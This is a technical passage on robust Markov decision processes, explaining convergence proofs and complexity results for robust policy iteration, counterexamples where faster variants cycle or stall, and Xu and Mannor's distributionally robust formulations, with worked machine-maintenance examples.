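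The proof needs exact evaluation for the equality T_π V^π = V^π. If the algorithm stops the evaluation early with a V that is too high, T_π V can lie below V, and the sequence may fall instead of rising.

The greedy step must account for the adversary's response, because otherwise T_π′ V^π = T V^π fails. Suppose the owner computes worst-case values correctly but compares actions using the nominal probabilities. If the current policy is careful running, whose worst-case value is 36.84, then running scores 10 + 0.81 × 36.84 = 39.84 and careful running scores 7 + 0.855 × 36.84 = 38.50. The owner switches to running, and the worst-case value drops to 27.03. In the next round, running scores 31.89 and careful running 30.11, so the procedure stops at the worse of the two policies.

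A discount factor below 1 makes T_π′ a contraction, so that the rising sequence ends at V^π′ and not somewhere else.

The proof doesn't require convex sets, so it also covers a finite list of candidate distributions for each state and action.

### How fast it converges, and when it stops

Let V_n be the worst-case value after n rounds. The proof showed that V_{n+1} ≥ T V_n, so a round of policy iteration gains at least as much as a step of value iteration from the same starting values. Since V* = T V*, this gives

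0 ≤ V* − V_{n+1} ≤ T V* − T V_n

and the contraction property bounds the right-hand side by γ times the largest gap between V* and V_n. Each round therefore multiplies the largest remaining gap by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to reduce it to a tenth. The guaranteed rate is the same as for robust value iteration, though Ho and colleagues note that policy iteration tends to do better in practice when γ is close to 1.

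When states and actions are finite, the algorithm also reaches the optimum exactly. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and none can repeat before the optimum because each round strictly raises some state's value and lowers none. Iyengar states this result and cites a textbook theorem for ordinary MDPs for the proof. The tie-breaking rule in step 2 matters because, if two optimal actions have equal scores and the algorithm may choose either, it could alternate between them forever and never pass the test in step 3. Asadi and colleagues always take the tied action with the smallest index, which adds at most two rounds at the end.

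### Randomized policies may never reach the optimum

With an s-rectangular set, the greedy step may have to choose a randomized rule. The operators are still monotone contractions, so monotone improvement and the rate γ carry over. The termination argument no longer applies because there are infinitely many randomized policies.

A small example shows what can happen. Let γ be 0.5, and let both actions in the start state pay 1. The adversary picks a number x between 0 and 1. Action A leads back to the start with probability x, and otherwise to a dead end worth 0. Action B leads with probability 1 − x to a state that pays 1 at every step, which is worth 2, and otherwise to the dead end. If the agent takes A with probability d and the start is worth V, the adversary can hold the expected value of the next state down to the smaller of dV and 2(1 − d). The agent does best to make the two equal,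 which gives d = 2/(V + 2). The robust Bellman equation is then

V = 1 + 0.5 · 2V/(V + 2)

which simplifies to V² = 2. The optimal value is √2, and the only optimal policy takes A with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

Starting from a policy that chooses by a fair coin flip, robust policy iteration produces policies with worst-case values 4/3, 7/5, 24/17, 41/29 and so on (1.333, 1.400, 1.412, 1.414). Every round improves the value and shrinks its gap to the optimum, √2, to about a sixth of its previous size. But the algorithm never reaches the optimum exactly, because every value and probability it produces is rational and √2 is irrational. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that s-rectangular problems with rational data can have a unique optimal policy with irrational probabilities.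 This matters little in practice, because one can stop when T V exceeds V by at most ε in every state, which guarantees that V is within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum.

### Evaluation is the adversary's own decision problem

In a robust MDP, step 1 requires solving the MDP that the adversary faces once the policy is fixed, which takes more than solving one linear equation per state.

Iyengar writes this as an optimization problem: find the highest values V that satisfy

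V(s) ≤ Σ_s′ p(s′) · [ r(s, π(s), s′) + γV(s′) ] for every s and every p in P(s, π(s))

For the policy that always runs the machine, this is V ≤ 10 + 0.9 × (1 − f) × V for every failure probability f up to 0.3. The constraint is tightest at f = 0.3, which gives V = 27.03. An ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. But if linear inequalities define the set, duality replaces these constraints with finitely many. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, use this to turn exact evaluation into a linear program whose size is polynomial in the size of the problem.

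Satia and Lave used an iterative method in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. As Iyengar describes it, the method fixes one distribution per state and solves the linear equations for the policy's values in that model. It then finds the worst distributions given those values. If they change nothing, it stops; otherwise it adopts them and solves the equations again. Iyengar objected that it was not clear that the method converges, and that Satia and Lave had not proved it.

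The procedure converges because it is policy iteration with the adversary as the decision-maker. The improvement theorem applies with the inequalities reversed, so each round lowers the policy's value or leaves it unchanged until the value reaches the worst case. Asadi and colleagues analyse the same loop, write out this argument for compact sets, and show that the gap again shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round. For the machine, if the loop starts from the nominal failure probability of 0.1, the policy's value is 52.63. The adversary's worst reply is a failure probability of 0.3, which lowers the value to 27.03, and further rounds leave both unchanged.

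Whether the loop also stops depends on the shape of the set. Satia and Lave used polytopes, which have finitely many corners, and at least one corner is always a worst distribution. If the loop always picks a corner, it stops after finitely many rounds because no combination of corners can recur before the end. On a set with a curved boundary, the loop may approach the worst case without reaching it.

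### How many rounds it takes

Finite termination alone is a weak guarantee, because a problem with 50 states and four actions has about 10³⁰ policies. In 2011 Yinyu Ye showed that, for fixed γ, the number of rounds ordinary policy iteration needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The robust counterpart was not proved until 2026, when Asadi and colleagues adapted Ye's proof to every compact (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set. Ye's proof works by showing that the algorithm keeps eliminating actions permanently.

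The loss of action a in state s is V*(s) minus the action's score against V*, which is what the agent gives up, in the worst case, by taking a once and playing optimally afterwards. For running the machine, the loss is 36.84 − 33.21 = 3.63. A policy that takes a in s falls short of V*(s) by at least the loss of a, because it cannot do better than optimal play afterwards. If G is the largest loss among the actions a policy takes, the policy gives up at most G per step, so it falls short of V* by at most G/(1 − γ) in any state. For running, the shortfall is 9.81, which lies between the bounds of 3.63 and 36.3.

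Suppose the algorithm produces a policy that is not yet optimal, and let G be that policy's largest loss, from action a in state s. The policy's largest shortfall is at most G/(1 − γ). Each round multiplies the largest shortfall by at most γ, so it is below G after L rounds, where L is large enough that γ^L < 1 − γ. Any policy that still takes a in s falls short by at least G, so the algorithm must have dropped that action in that state by then, and it can never return to it. With n states and m actions, there are nm state-action pairs, and the algorithm permanently drops at least one every L rounds, so it finishes within nmL + 2 rounds.

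The smallest such L is roughly log(1 − γ)/log γ, which is about 22 for γ = 0.9, 458 for γ = 0.99 and 6,900 for γ = 0.999. With 50 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 4,400 rounds instead of 10³⁰.

This bound counts rounds, and every round contains an exact evaluation, so the total running time depends on how hard evaluation is. The best outcome would be a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the problem and not on how many digits its numbers have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, found the first such bound in January, for sets that limit the largest error in any single probability. Earlier authors had claimed that polynomial time for these sets followed from a theorem about stochastic games. But the known translation into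 a game gives the adversary one action for every corner of the set, and the number of corners can be exponential. Further results followed within the year:

| Ambiguity set for each state and action | Exact evaluation at fixed γ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | strongly polynomial | Asadi and colleagues (January) |
| L1 | strongly polynomial | Asadi and colleagues (May) |
| Intervals, weighted L1, Wasserstein | strongly polynomial | Zhong and Ye |
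| Any set defined by linear inequalities | polynomial | Suilen and Pérez |
| L_p for whole numbers p above 1 | at least as hard as comparing sums of p-th roots | Asadi and colleagues (May) |

(A Wasserstein set limits the cost of moving probability mass between states, where moving it further costs more.)

For L1 and L∞ sets, the proofs avoid depending on the number of corners by using a structure that the adversary's best replies share. Each reply keeps every probability at its nominal value, shifts it by a fixed amount, or sets it to 0 or 1, with at most one exception per distribution. The distance between the current reply and the optimal one therefore has few possible orders of magnitude. Since that distance must halve within a bounded number of rounds, the loop soon ends.

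The strongly polynomial results probably won't extend to all sets defined by linear inequalities any time soon. Zhong and Ye show that every linear program can be rewritten as a robust MDP with such sets, even at a fixed γ, so extending the results would settle the famous open problem of whether linear programs can be solved in strongly polynomial time. They also encode a finite sequence of evaluation and improvement steps in one linear program that gives the exact optimal value. At fixed γ the program has polynomial size, so (s,a)-rectangular problems with these sets have the practical convex formulation they had lacked since Iyengar's report.

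The hardness result for L_p sets comes from irrational numbers. With q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), next-state values (10, 5, 0) and an L2 radius of 0.1, the worst-case expectation is 6.5 − √2/2, or about 5.79. In a larger model, deciding whether a policy's worst-case value reaches a given threshold can require comparing a sum of many such roots with a whole number. For square roots, this comparison problem was posed in 1976, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for it. The difficulty affects only exact answers, and robust value iteration can still easily approximate the worst-case value to any fixed accuracy.

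Much less is known about s-rectangular sets. Suilen and Pérez place the problem of deciding whether any policy reaches a given worst-case value in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, they place it in NP, which is generally believed to be much smaller.

### When γ approaches 1

All of these polynomial bounds treat γ as a constant. If γ is part of the input, policy iteration can be very slow even without an adversary. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs ordinary MDPs with no randomness and at most two actions per state in which the successive policies count upwards in binary, so the number of rounds is exponential in the number of states. This lower bound also applies to robust policy iteration, because an ordinary MDP is a robust MDP with a radius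 of zero. With N states, these examples need a γ within 4^−N of 1, which is far closer than in any practical problem. Switching to a different algorithm may not help in the robust case. Suilen and Pérez show that a polynomial-time method for robust MDPs with any γ would also solve parity games, a type of infinite two-player game on a graph, in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open question.

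Some problems have no discounting at all and judge a policy by its average reward per step. The improvement proof then loses its last step, since T_π′ no longer contracts the largest difference between two lists of values. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) relies on a recently discovered substitute, a semi-norm in which the average-reward operator does contract. (A semi-norm is a measure of size that can be zero for a list that isn't zero.)

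*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) gives conditions under which a robust Bellman equation holds with the same optimal average reward for every starting state. For total-variation and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius is enough. For relative-entropy sets, in the nominal model the agent must be able to travel between all the states that matter, and the radius must be too small for the adversary to remove any transition. Some stationary policy is then optimal, and it can be deterministic if the set is (s,a)-rectangular but may have to be randomized if the set is only s-rectangular. The paper's algorithm instead solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1, where the bound on the number of policy-iteration rounds is weakest.

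### Measured counts

In Iyengar's timing tests, robust policy iteration needed far fewer rounds than its theoretical limit. On random problems with 500 states, ten actions and γ = 0.9, it took about 3 rounds on average, against a limit of roughly 110,000. Robust value iteration took about 151 steps. The number of rounds for policy iteration barely changed with the confidence level of the uncertainty set or the number of states, and was 3.8 at 2,000 states.

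The saving in time was much smaller. With 500 states and a 95% confidence level, policy iteration took 7.1 seconds and value iteration took 8.8. With 2,000 states, they took 323 and 650 seconds. Each round of policy iteration includes a full evaluation, which Iyengar carried out by applying T_π repeatedly instead of solving the optimization problem. Each application takes less computation than a step of value iteration, because it needs one inner minimum per state instead of ten, but every evaluation requires many applications. Because he evaluated policies this way, his counts are for very accurate evaluations rather than exact ones.

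Asadi and colleagues computed everything exactly, using fractions instead of rounded decimals, for L1 and L∞ uncertainty sets and up to 256 states. On four standard benchmarks, including a machine-replacement problem, the number of rounds grew very slowly and stayed in the low double digits. On a fifth problem, a long chain that they designed to be slow, it grew in proportion to the number of states, which is still several orders of magnitude below the bound. Exact evaluation is the main obstacle to testing much larger problems. Ho and colleagues point out that solving a large linear program in every round restricts robust policy iteration to small problems, and Iyengar expected most practical applications to replace exact evaluation with a few steps of value iteration.

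## Which faster versions lose the guarantee, and how can it be restored?

Exact robust policy iteration is slow because every round solves the adversary's whole decision problem, whereas an ordinary MDP needs only one system of linear equations. Several faster methods are meant to need as little computation as an ordinary MDP, but some lose monotone improvement and some may never reach the optimum.

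Doing less work in the greedy step preserves the guarantee, but doing less in the evaluation step can break it. For compact convex s-rectangular uncertainty sets, Grand-Clément proves that changing the policy at just one state where a better choice exists raises that state's worst-case value and lowers no other state's.

### Freezing the adversary

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the most tempting shortcut in 1969. They designed it for Markov games, in which two players with opposed interests act in every state, but it carries over to robust MDPs if the adversary's distributions serve as the second player's actions. Each round has two steps:

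1. Given the current values V, find the agent's best choice in every state together with the adversary's worst reply, as the robust Bellman operator T does.
2. Hold both choices fixed, solve one system of linear equations for the value of the pair, and use the result as the new V.

Robust policy iteration, called the Hoffman–Karp algorithm in game theory, differs from the shortcut only in step 2, where it lets the adversary choose again in response to the new policy. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) cites a 1978 paper by van der Wal for the finding that the shortcut is faster in practice than value iteration. Van der Wal's paper also showed that the shortcut can cycle forever.

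One state is enough to produce a cycle. Let γ be 0.9. Under action A, the adversary chooses the probability of staying in the state, anywhere from 0 to 1. Staying gives a reward of 1, while exiting gives 0 and ends the process. Action B always stays and gives a reward of −1. Always taking B has a value of −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. Always taking A has a worst-case value of 0, the best achievable, because the adversary can end the process at once.

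Starting from the value of B, the shortcut does the following:

| Round | V | Score of A | Score of B | Choices held fixed | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −8 (adversary stays) | −10 | A, stay | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 (adversary exits) | 8 | B | −10 |

Round 3 repeats round 1, so the values alternate between −10 and 10 forever. Robust policy iteration also switches from B to A in its first round, but it then evaluates A against the worst reply to A, which gives 0. Action B now scores −1, so the algorithm stops at the optimum after one switch.

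The shortcut fails because the adversary's reply was the worst one against the old values but is not the worst against the new policy. At V = −10, the estimated future value is so low that keeping the agent in the state hurts it more than letting it out. But once the agent takes A at every step, staying gives it a reward of 1 each time, so the same reply is the best possible one for the agent. The resulting value of 10 is not the worst-case value of any policy, so the improvement theorem doesn't apply to it. In every odd round, the shortcut finds the optimal policy but assigns it a value of 10 instead of 0.

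The shortcut is also Newton's method for the equation TV − V = 0: it replaces T by the straight line that matches it at the current V and solves the equation for that line. In the example, T has three pieces:

- TV = 1 + 0.9V for V below −1.11
- TV = 0 for V between −1.11 and 1.11
- TV = −1 + 0.9V for V above 1.11

The first line leads to 10 and the last to −10. Without an adversary, T is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, so after its first step Newton's method approaches the optimum from below and cannot overshoot. With an adversary, T combines a maximum and a minimum, so it is neither convex nor concave. The shortcut finds the optimum in one round from any starting value between −1.11 and 1.11, so a few successful test runs are weak evidence that it will converge on the next problem.

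### A repair that can search forever

Filar and Tolwinski tried to fix the method in 1991 by taking smaller and smaller fractions of the Newton step until the sum of squared residuals falls by enough. The residual of V in a state is the difference between TV and V there, and it is zero in every state only at the optimum. This fix works in the one-state example. The squared residual is 4 at both −10 and 10, so the method rejects the full step, and half a step lands on 0.

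Filar and Tolwinski published a proof that their method always converges. In 2016 another group suspected a gap in the proof, and Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, confirmed it with a three-state counterexample. In the example, the agent has no choices and γ is 0.6. The start state gives a reward of −0.71, and the adversary then sends the process either to a bad state, where the reward is −0.5 forever, or to a good state, where it is 0.5 forever. If all values start at 0, the two destinations look equally bad to the adversary, so it may choose the good state. With that choice fixed, the Newton step points towards values of −1.25 for the bad state, 1.25 for the good state and 0.04 for the start.

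Any step in this direction, however short, makes the bad state look worse than the good one. The adversary's reply then flips, and the residual of the start state grows. For a fraction α of the full step, the sum of squared residuals is about

1 + 0.12α + 1.13α²

which is above its initial value of 1 for every positive α. The method therefore keeps trying shorter steps and never takes one. (If the tie goes to the bad state instead, the first full step gives the correct values.)

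The original theorem assumes different starting values, all equal to the largest absolute reward, but Badger and colleagues give a second example in which the method fails from those values too. The proof doesn't account for kinks in the sum of squared residuals, which occur where the adversary's reply changes. At a kink, there may be no step that reduces the sum. Both counterexamples start at a kink. Badger and colleagues think the method could also fail from other starting points, with the steps shrinking towards a kink without crossing it, but they don't prove this.

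### Checking the residual

Their own method, residual-conditioned policy iteration, keeps the shortcut but checks its result before using it. Let ψ(V) be the largest absolute residual of V in any state. If T is computed exactly, a round goes as follows:

1. Choose the agent's policy and the adversary's reply together from V, hold both fixed, and solve for their value U, as in the shortcut.
2. Compute ψ(U). If γ^(m−1) · ψ(U) is larger than ψ(V), discard U and replace V by TV, which is one step of value iteration. The number m is a limit on repair steps that the user sets in advance.
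3. Otherwise apply T to U until ψ(U) is at most γψ(V), which takes at most m applications and often none. Then replace V by U.
4. Stop if 2γψ(V)/(1 − γ) is within the desired tolerance.

Because T is a γ-contraction, ψ(TV) is at most γψ(V). Both branches therefore reduce the residual to at most γ times its previous value, so the method cannot cycle, and it has the same bound on the number of rounds as value iteration. When the shortcut works well, the residual can fall much faster.

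In the one-state example with m = 0, the method starts at V = −10, where the residual is 2. The shortcut proposes 10, which also has a residual of 2. This exceeds the permitted 1.8, so the method discards the proposal and moves to −8. The same thing happens five more times, until V reaches −0.63. At that value, the adversary switches from staying to exiting, the shortcut proposes 0, and the method accepts it.

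This safeguard restores convergence but not monotone improvement. With no limit on m, the same example again takes seven rounds, plus 21 repair steps. The chosen action alternates between A and B until the end, and the policy's worst-case value alternates between 0 and −10. Stopping early could therefore leave the user with the bad policy.

(Anyone implementing the method should recompute the policy at the end. The published listing returns the policy chosen at the start of the last round, but the guarantee is for the policy that is greedy for the final values, and the two can differ.)

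### What an inexact evaluation can cost

Another way to save time is to let the adversary keep responding but stop the evaluation early. More computation can make the resulting error as small as one likes, unlike the error from holding the adversary's reply fixed. In their paper on partial policy iteration, Ho and colleagues work out how much harm stopping early can do.

Suppose V differs from the worst-case value V^π of the current policy by at most ε in every state, and let π′ be the greedy policy for V. Lowering every entry of a list by ε lowers the result of T_π or T_π′ by γε. Therefore

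T_π′ V^π ≥ T_π′ V − γε ≥ T_π V − γε ≥ T_π V^π − 2γε = V^π − 2γε

The second inequality holds because π′ is greedy for V. The other two each replace V^π by V or V by V^π, at a cost of γε. So one step of the new policy, followed by the old policy, loses at most 2γε. When the new policy applies at every step, these losses add up to at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which gives

V^π′ ≥ V^π − 2γε/(1 − γ)

This is the exact improvement theorem when ε = 0. If ε is positive, a round can lower the worst-case value, but by no more than this amount.

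The bound cannot be improved, even without an adversary. Suppose that in state 1 the agent can either stay, with reward −x, or move to state 2, with reward 0 from then on. The current policy moves, so both states have value 0. If the evaluation instead estimates ε for state 1 and −ε for state 2, then staying has an estimated value of −x + γε and moving has −γε. The agent therefore switches to staying whenever x is below 2γε. When x is just below 2γε, the switch lowers the true value of state 1 by almost 2γε/(1 − γ).

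Such losses can recur in every round. Combining the bound with the contraction property, Ho and colleagues show that the largest gap between a policy's worst-case value and the optimum satisfies

next gap ≤ γ · current gap + 2γε/(1 − γ)

If ε stays the same from round to round, the gap eventually settles at or below 2γε/(1 − γ)².

| γ | Largest loss in one round | Long-run gap to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
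| 0.9 | 18ε | 180ε |
| 0.99 | 198ε | 19,800ε |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. An evaluation error of 0.01 then allows a loss of up to 1.98 in one round. The long-run bound is 198, which is larger than the entire range of values, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a long-run gap of at most 1 would require an evaluation error of no more than about 0.00005. The same arithmetic applies whether the error comes from stopping early or from approximating the values with a neural network.

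These are worst cases, and a user can often do better by checking the final result. If π is greedy for V, its worst-case value is within 2γψ(V)/(1 − γ) of the optimum, however inaccurate the earlier rounds were. Residual-conditioned policy iteration uses this as its stopping test, which works for any method that can compute T exactly.

### Stopping the evaluation early

*Robust Modified Policy Iteration* (Kaufman and Schaefer, 2013) applies T_π a fixed number of times in each round instead of evaluating π exactly. Each application recomputes the inner minimum, so the adversary's choice is never held fixed. With one application per round the method is robust value iteration, and with infinitely many it is robust policy iteration.

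The choice of starting values can restore a form of monotonicity. Suppose that V ≤ TV at the start, which holds, for example, if every entry of V equals the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. If π is greedy for V, then T_π V = TV, and the sequence

V ≤ T_π V ≤ T_π² V ≤ …

rises towards V^π, as in the exact case. Wherever the method stops, the new values are at least TV and at most V^π, and they again satisfy the starting condition. The computed values therefore never fall, and they are always a true lower bound on what the current policy earns in the worst case. The policy's own worst-case value can still dip between rounds, but never below this bound.

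In the earlier machine example, suppose the values start at 0 and each round has three applications. In the first round, the method chooses normal running, and the value of a working machine rises to 20.27. In the second, it switches to careful running, and the value rises to 28.03. The value eventually converges to 36.84. After these two rounds, the method has compared the two actions twice, while value iteration would have compared them six times.

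Ho and colleagues write that no convergence rate comparable to their own is known for this method. But if the inner minima are exact and V ≤ TV at the start, a rate follows from the argument above. Each round ends at or above TV, so the computed values approach the optimum at least as fast as in value iteration.

Kaufman and Schaefer developed the method for (s,a)-rectangular sets, and it requires evaluating each policy by repeatedly applying T_π. If the adversary instead improves its reply by policy iteration, the values approach V^π from above, so stopping early leaves them too high and breaks the rising sequence. The method does allow the inner minimum to be inexact, within a specified tolerance.

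They also introduce stopping rules based on the span, which is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of TV − V. Adding the same constant to every state's value doesn't change how actions compare, so an error shared by all states doesn't affect the greedy policy. If the span is d, the greedy policy is within γd/(1 − γ) of the optimum. Since d is at most 2ψ(V), this test is never stricter than the one based on ψ and can stop much earlier.

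Partial policy iteration, the method of Ho and colleagues, drops several of these restrictions. It also covers s-rectangular sets, and any method may solve the adversary's problem, including policy iteration. In round k, the evaluation stops once T_π V and V differ by at most (1 − γ)ε_k in every state, which guarantees that V is within ε_k of V^π. The tolerances must shrink faster than the powers of γ: each has to be at most γ^c times the one before, for some c greater than 1. The gap to the optimum after k further rounds is then at most

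γ^k · ( initial gap + 2ε₁ / ((1 − γ^(c−1))(1 − γ)) )

where the initial gap is that of the first policy. This is the same rate as for exact robust policy iteration, but the constant can be large. With γ = 0.99 and c = 2, the second term is 20,000ε₁, and it takes almost 1,000 rounds to shrink that to ε₁. A small first tolerance avoids this but makes the early evaluations more expensive, when the policies are still poor and accuracy is worth least.

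Ho and colleagues acknowledge that policies can get worse in the short run. By the bound above, round k can lower the worst-case value by at most 2γε_k/(1 − γ), so the largest possible drop shrinks as the tolerance does.

### Measured run times

Badger and colleagues compared these methods, except robust modified policy iteration, on random problems with L1 ambiguity sets. They also included a method by Winnicki and Srikant, which restores convergence by mixing value iteration with a fixed number of evaluation steps. The large inventory problems had 40 to 200 states and discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. These are the median times in seconds:

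| Method | Always converges | Small inventory | Small gambler's ruin | Large inventory | Large gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-conditioned, no limit on m | yes | 0.1 | 4.7 | 84.8 | 23.7 |
| Residual-conditioned, m = 0 | yes | 0.2 | 5.1 | 87.8 | 23.7 |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | no | 0.1 | 4.8 | 87.2 | 23.6 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | no | 0.2 | 5.6 | 86.9 | 23.3 |
| Value iteration | yes | 2.4 | 8.7 | 23,629.6 | 145.2 |
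| Winnicki–Srikant | yes | 0.8 | 5.2 | – | – |
| Partial policy iteration | yes | 0.4 | 10.6 | – | – |
| Robust policy iteration | yes | 0.4 | 14.4 | – | – |

(A dash means that there is no result for the large problems, which only the faster methods could solve within the time limits.)

On the large inventory problems, residual-conditioned policy iteration took under a minute and a half, while value iteration took more than six and a half hours. The safeguard adds almost no running time compared with the unprotected shortcut. The shortcut's good median is misleading because the shortcut got stuck in cycles on inventory problems, and a median doesn't show how bad such runs are.

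The speed advantage of partial policy iteration depends on the problem. In the tests by Ho and colleagues, partial policy iteration was several orders of magnitude faster than value iteration. But value iteration was faster than both partial and exact robust policy iteration in gambler's ruin, where a gambler bets repeatedly until reaching a target sum or going broke. The only reward is for reaching the target, and its effect on the value estimates has to spread backwards from state to state through successive greedy steps, so accurate evaluations in the early rounds are largely wasted.

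Inventory problems have many actions and many possible transitions, so each application of T is expensive, and the methods that need fewest applications gain most. Cheaper applications of T would probably narrow the gap, and they don't put any guarantee at risk. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, show that for (s,a)-rectangular L_p sets the inner minimum is just the nominal expectation minus a penalty:

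worst-case expectation = nominal expectation − radius × κ

Here κ measures how much the next-state values vary. For an L1 set, it is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. For an L2 set, it is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean. In the earlier L1 example, where the next-state values run from 0 to 10, the formula gives 6.5 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.5, which matches the result of moving the probability mass by hand.

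If rewards don't depend on the next state, κ is the same for every state and action, so each application of T needs to compute it only once. The formula requires a radius small enough that no probability becomes negative. With a radius of 1.2, it gives 0.5 instead of the true minimum of 1, because it takes more probability from the best state than that state has. Within that limit, an application of T takes about as long as in an ordinary MDP, up to logarithmic factors, and the adversary still chooses a new response each time.

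## What did Xu and Mannor add with distributions over models?

Under the worst-case criterion, the machine's owner chooses careful running, however unlikely the worst failure probabilities are. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor looked for ways to take likelihood into account. They first weighed a policy's worst-case value against its nominal value. Later they let the designer state how probable various sets of models are, and looked for the policy that does best under the worst probability distribution that fits those statements.

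### Trading nominal value for worst-case value

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that worst-case analysis treats the nominal model as just another member of the ambiguity set, although it may be close to the truth. They instead maximize

λ · (nominal value) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case value)

for every weight λ from 0 to 1. The solutions trace out the Pareto efficient policies, meaning those that no other policy beats on one value without losing on the other. The designer can then look at the whole curve before choosing a point on it, and doesn't have to guess a weight in advance.

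This is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. A policy then makes the same discounted visits to each state and action in the nominal and worst cases, because the transition probabilities are the same in both. If each reward has its own interval, the problem for a given λ is an ordinary MDP in which every reward equals λ times its nominal value plus (1 − λ) times its lowest value. Suppose the machine's failure probabilities are known to be 0.1 and 0.05, careful running gives a certain reward of 7, and normal running gives a nominal reward of 10 that could be as low as 8. The reward for normal running in this MDP is 8 + 2λ, and normal running is the better policy once λ exceeds 0.59.

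Xu and Mannor also allow linear inequalities that link the rewards within a state. The discounted problem is then a linear program with λ in its objective. Their algorithm solves this program at one end of the range of λ, then moves from corner to corner of the feasible set as λ changes. This works because each corner stays optimal over an interval of λ. The number of corners can be exponential, but the method works well in practice.

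They tried it on a maintenance problem in which running costs are uncertain and rise with the machine's wear. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, had a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy at the other end of the curve had a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68, so cutting the worst case by 12% raised the nominal cost by 12%.

Uncertain transition probabilities make the trade-off much harder. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the process starts by moving to X or Y with equal probability. From X, it earns a reward of 10 under the nominal model but moves to Z under the worst model. From Y, it moves to Z under both. The agent has a choice only in Z, where a safe action earns 5 under either model and a risky one earns 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst. If both models have equal weight, an agent that came through Y should choose the risky action, since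 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that came through X should choose the safe one, because the process never goes from X to Z under the nominal model, so the choice affects only the worst-case value, and 5 is more than 4. Since the best action can depend on how the agent reached a state, an optimal policy may have to depend on the whole history, and Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem may be intractable in general.

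The same effect occurs with the machine. With λ = 0.7, always running normally scores 44.95 and always running carefully scores 44.85, but running carefully for five steps and normally after that scores 45.21. The machine is less likely to survive each step in the worst model than in the nominal one, so later steps contribute relatively little to the worst-case value, and the weight shifts towards the nominal model over time.

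### Sets of models with minimum probabilities

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown parameters as random. The designer doesn't know their distribution but can give, for each state, a series of nested parameter sets

O₁ ⊆ O₂ ⊆ … ⊆ O_n

with a minimum probability α_i for each. The outermost set has probability 1. Statistical confidence regions at several levels are a natural source of such sets. A distribution is admissible if it gives every set at least its minimum probability and draws the parameters of different states independently. The problem is then

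max over policies π of ( min over admissible distributions μ of E[ V(π, P) ] )

where μ determines the random model P. (The rewards can be random too.) The adversary no longer picks a model. It picks a distribution over models, and the policy's score is an average over that distribution.

Suppose the machine's failure probability depends on the batch of parts in use, and each step uses a new batch. With a probability of at least 95%, the batch is standard, and the failure probability is between 0.08 and 0.12 under normal running and between 0.04 and 0.06 under careful running. Otherwise, the failure probability can be anything up to the old limits of 0.3 under normal running and 0.10 under careful running.

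### Why only the mean matters

If the failure probabilities in two successive steps are f₁ and f₂, the machine survives both with probability (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). Since f₁ and f₂ are drawn independently, the expected value of this product is the product of the expected values. The same holds for any number of steps, so two distributions with the same mean give the machine the same chance of surviving to any date, and the same expected reward.

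The argument works in any MDP. The probability of a path through the states is a product of transition probabilities, one for each step. If every visit to a state brings a fresh, independent draw, the expected product is again the product of the means. Therefore

E[ V(π, P) ] = V(π, mean of P)

This holds even for policies that depend on the whole history, as long as the agent sees only states and actions, not the draws.

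The adversary's choice of a distribution therefore matters only through its mean, and the set of admissible distributions can be replaced by the set of their means. That gives an ordinary robust MDP. For convex nested sets, the set of means in a state consists of all weighted sums

α₁p₁ + (α₂ − α₁)p₂ + … + (1 − α_{n−1})p_n, with each p_i in O_i

The adversary must put probability α₁ in the innermost set, but it can put all of it on the worst point in that set. It can then put the next α₂ − α₁ on the worst point in the second set, and so on outwards.

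For the machine, the worst mean failure probability is 0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.129 under normal running and 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.062 under careful running. The value of normal running is then 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.871) = 46.27, and the value of careful running is 7 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.938) = 44.93.

| Policy | Nominal value | Worst-case value, outer limits only | Value under the worst admissible distribution |
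|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 52.63 | 27.03 | 46.27 |
| Run carefully | 48.28 | 36.84 | 44.93 |

So normal running is again the better choice at 95%, but careful running would be better if the designer could vouch for standard batches only with a probability below about 89%.

### Parameters that stay fixed

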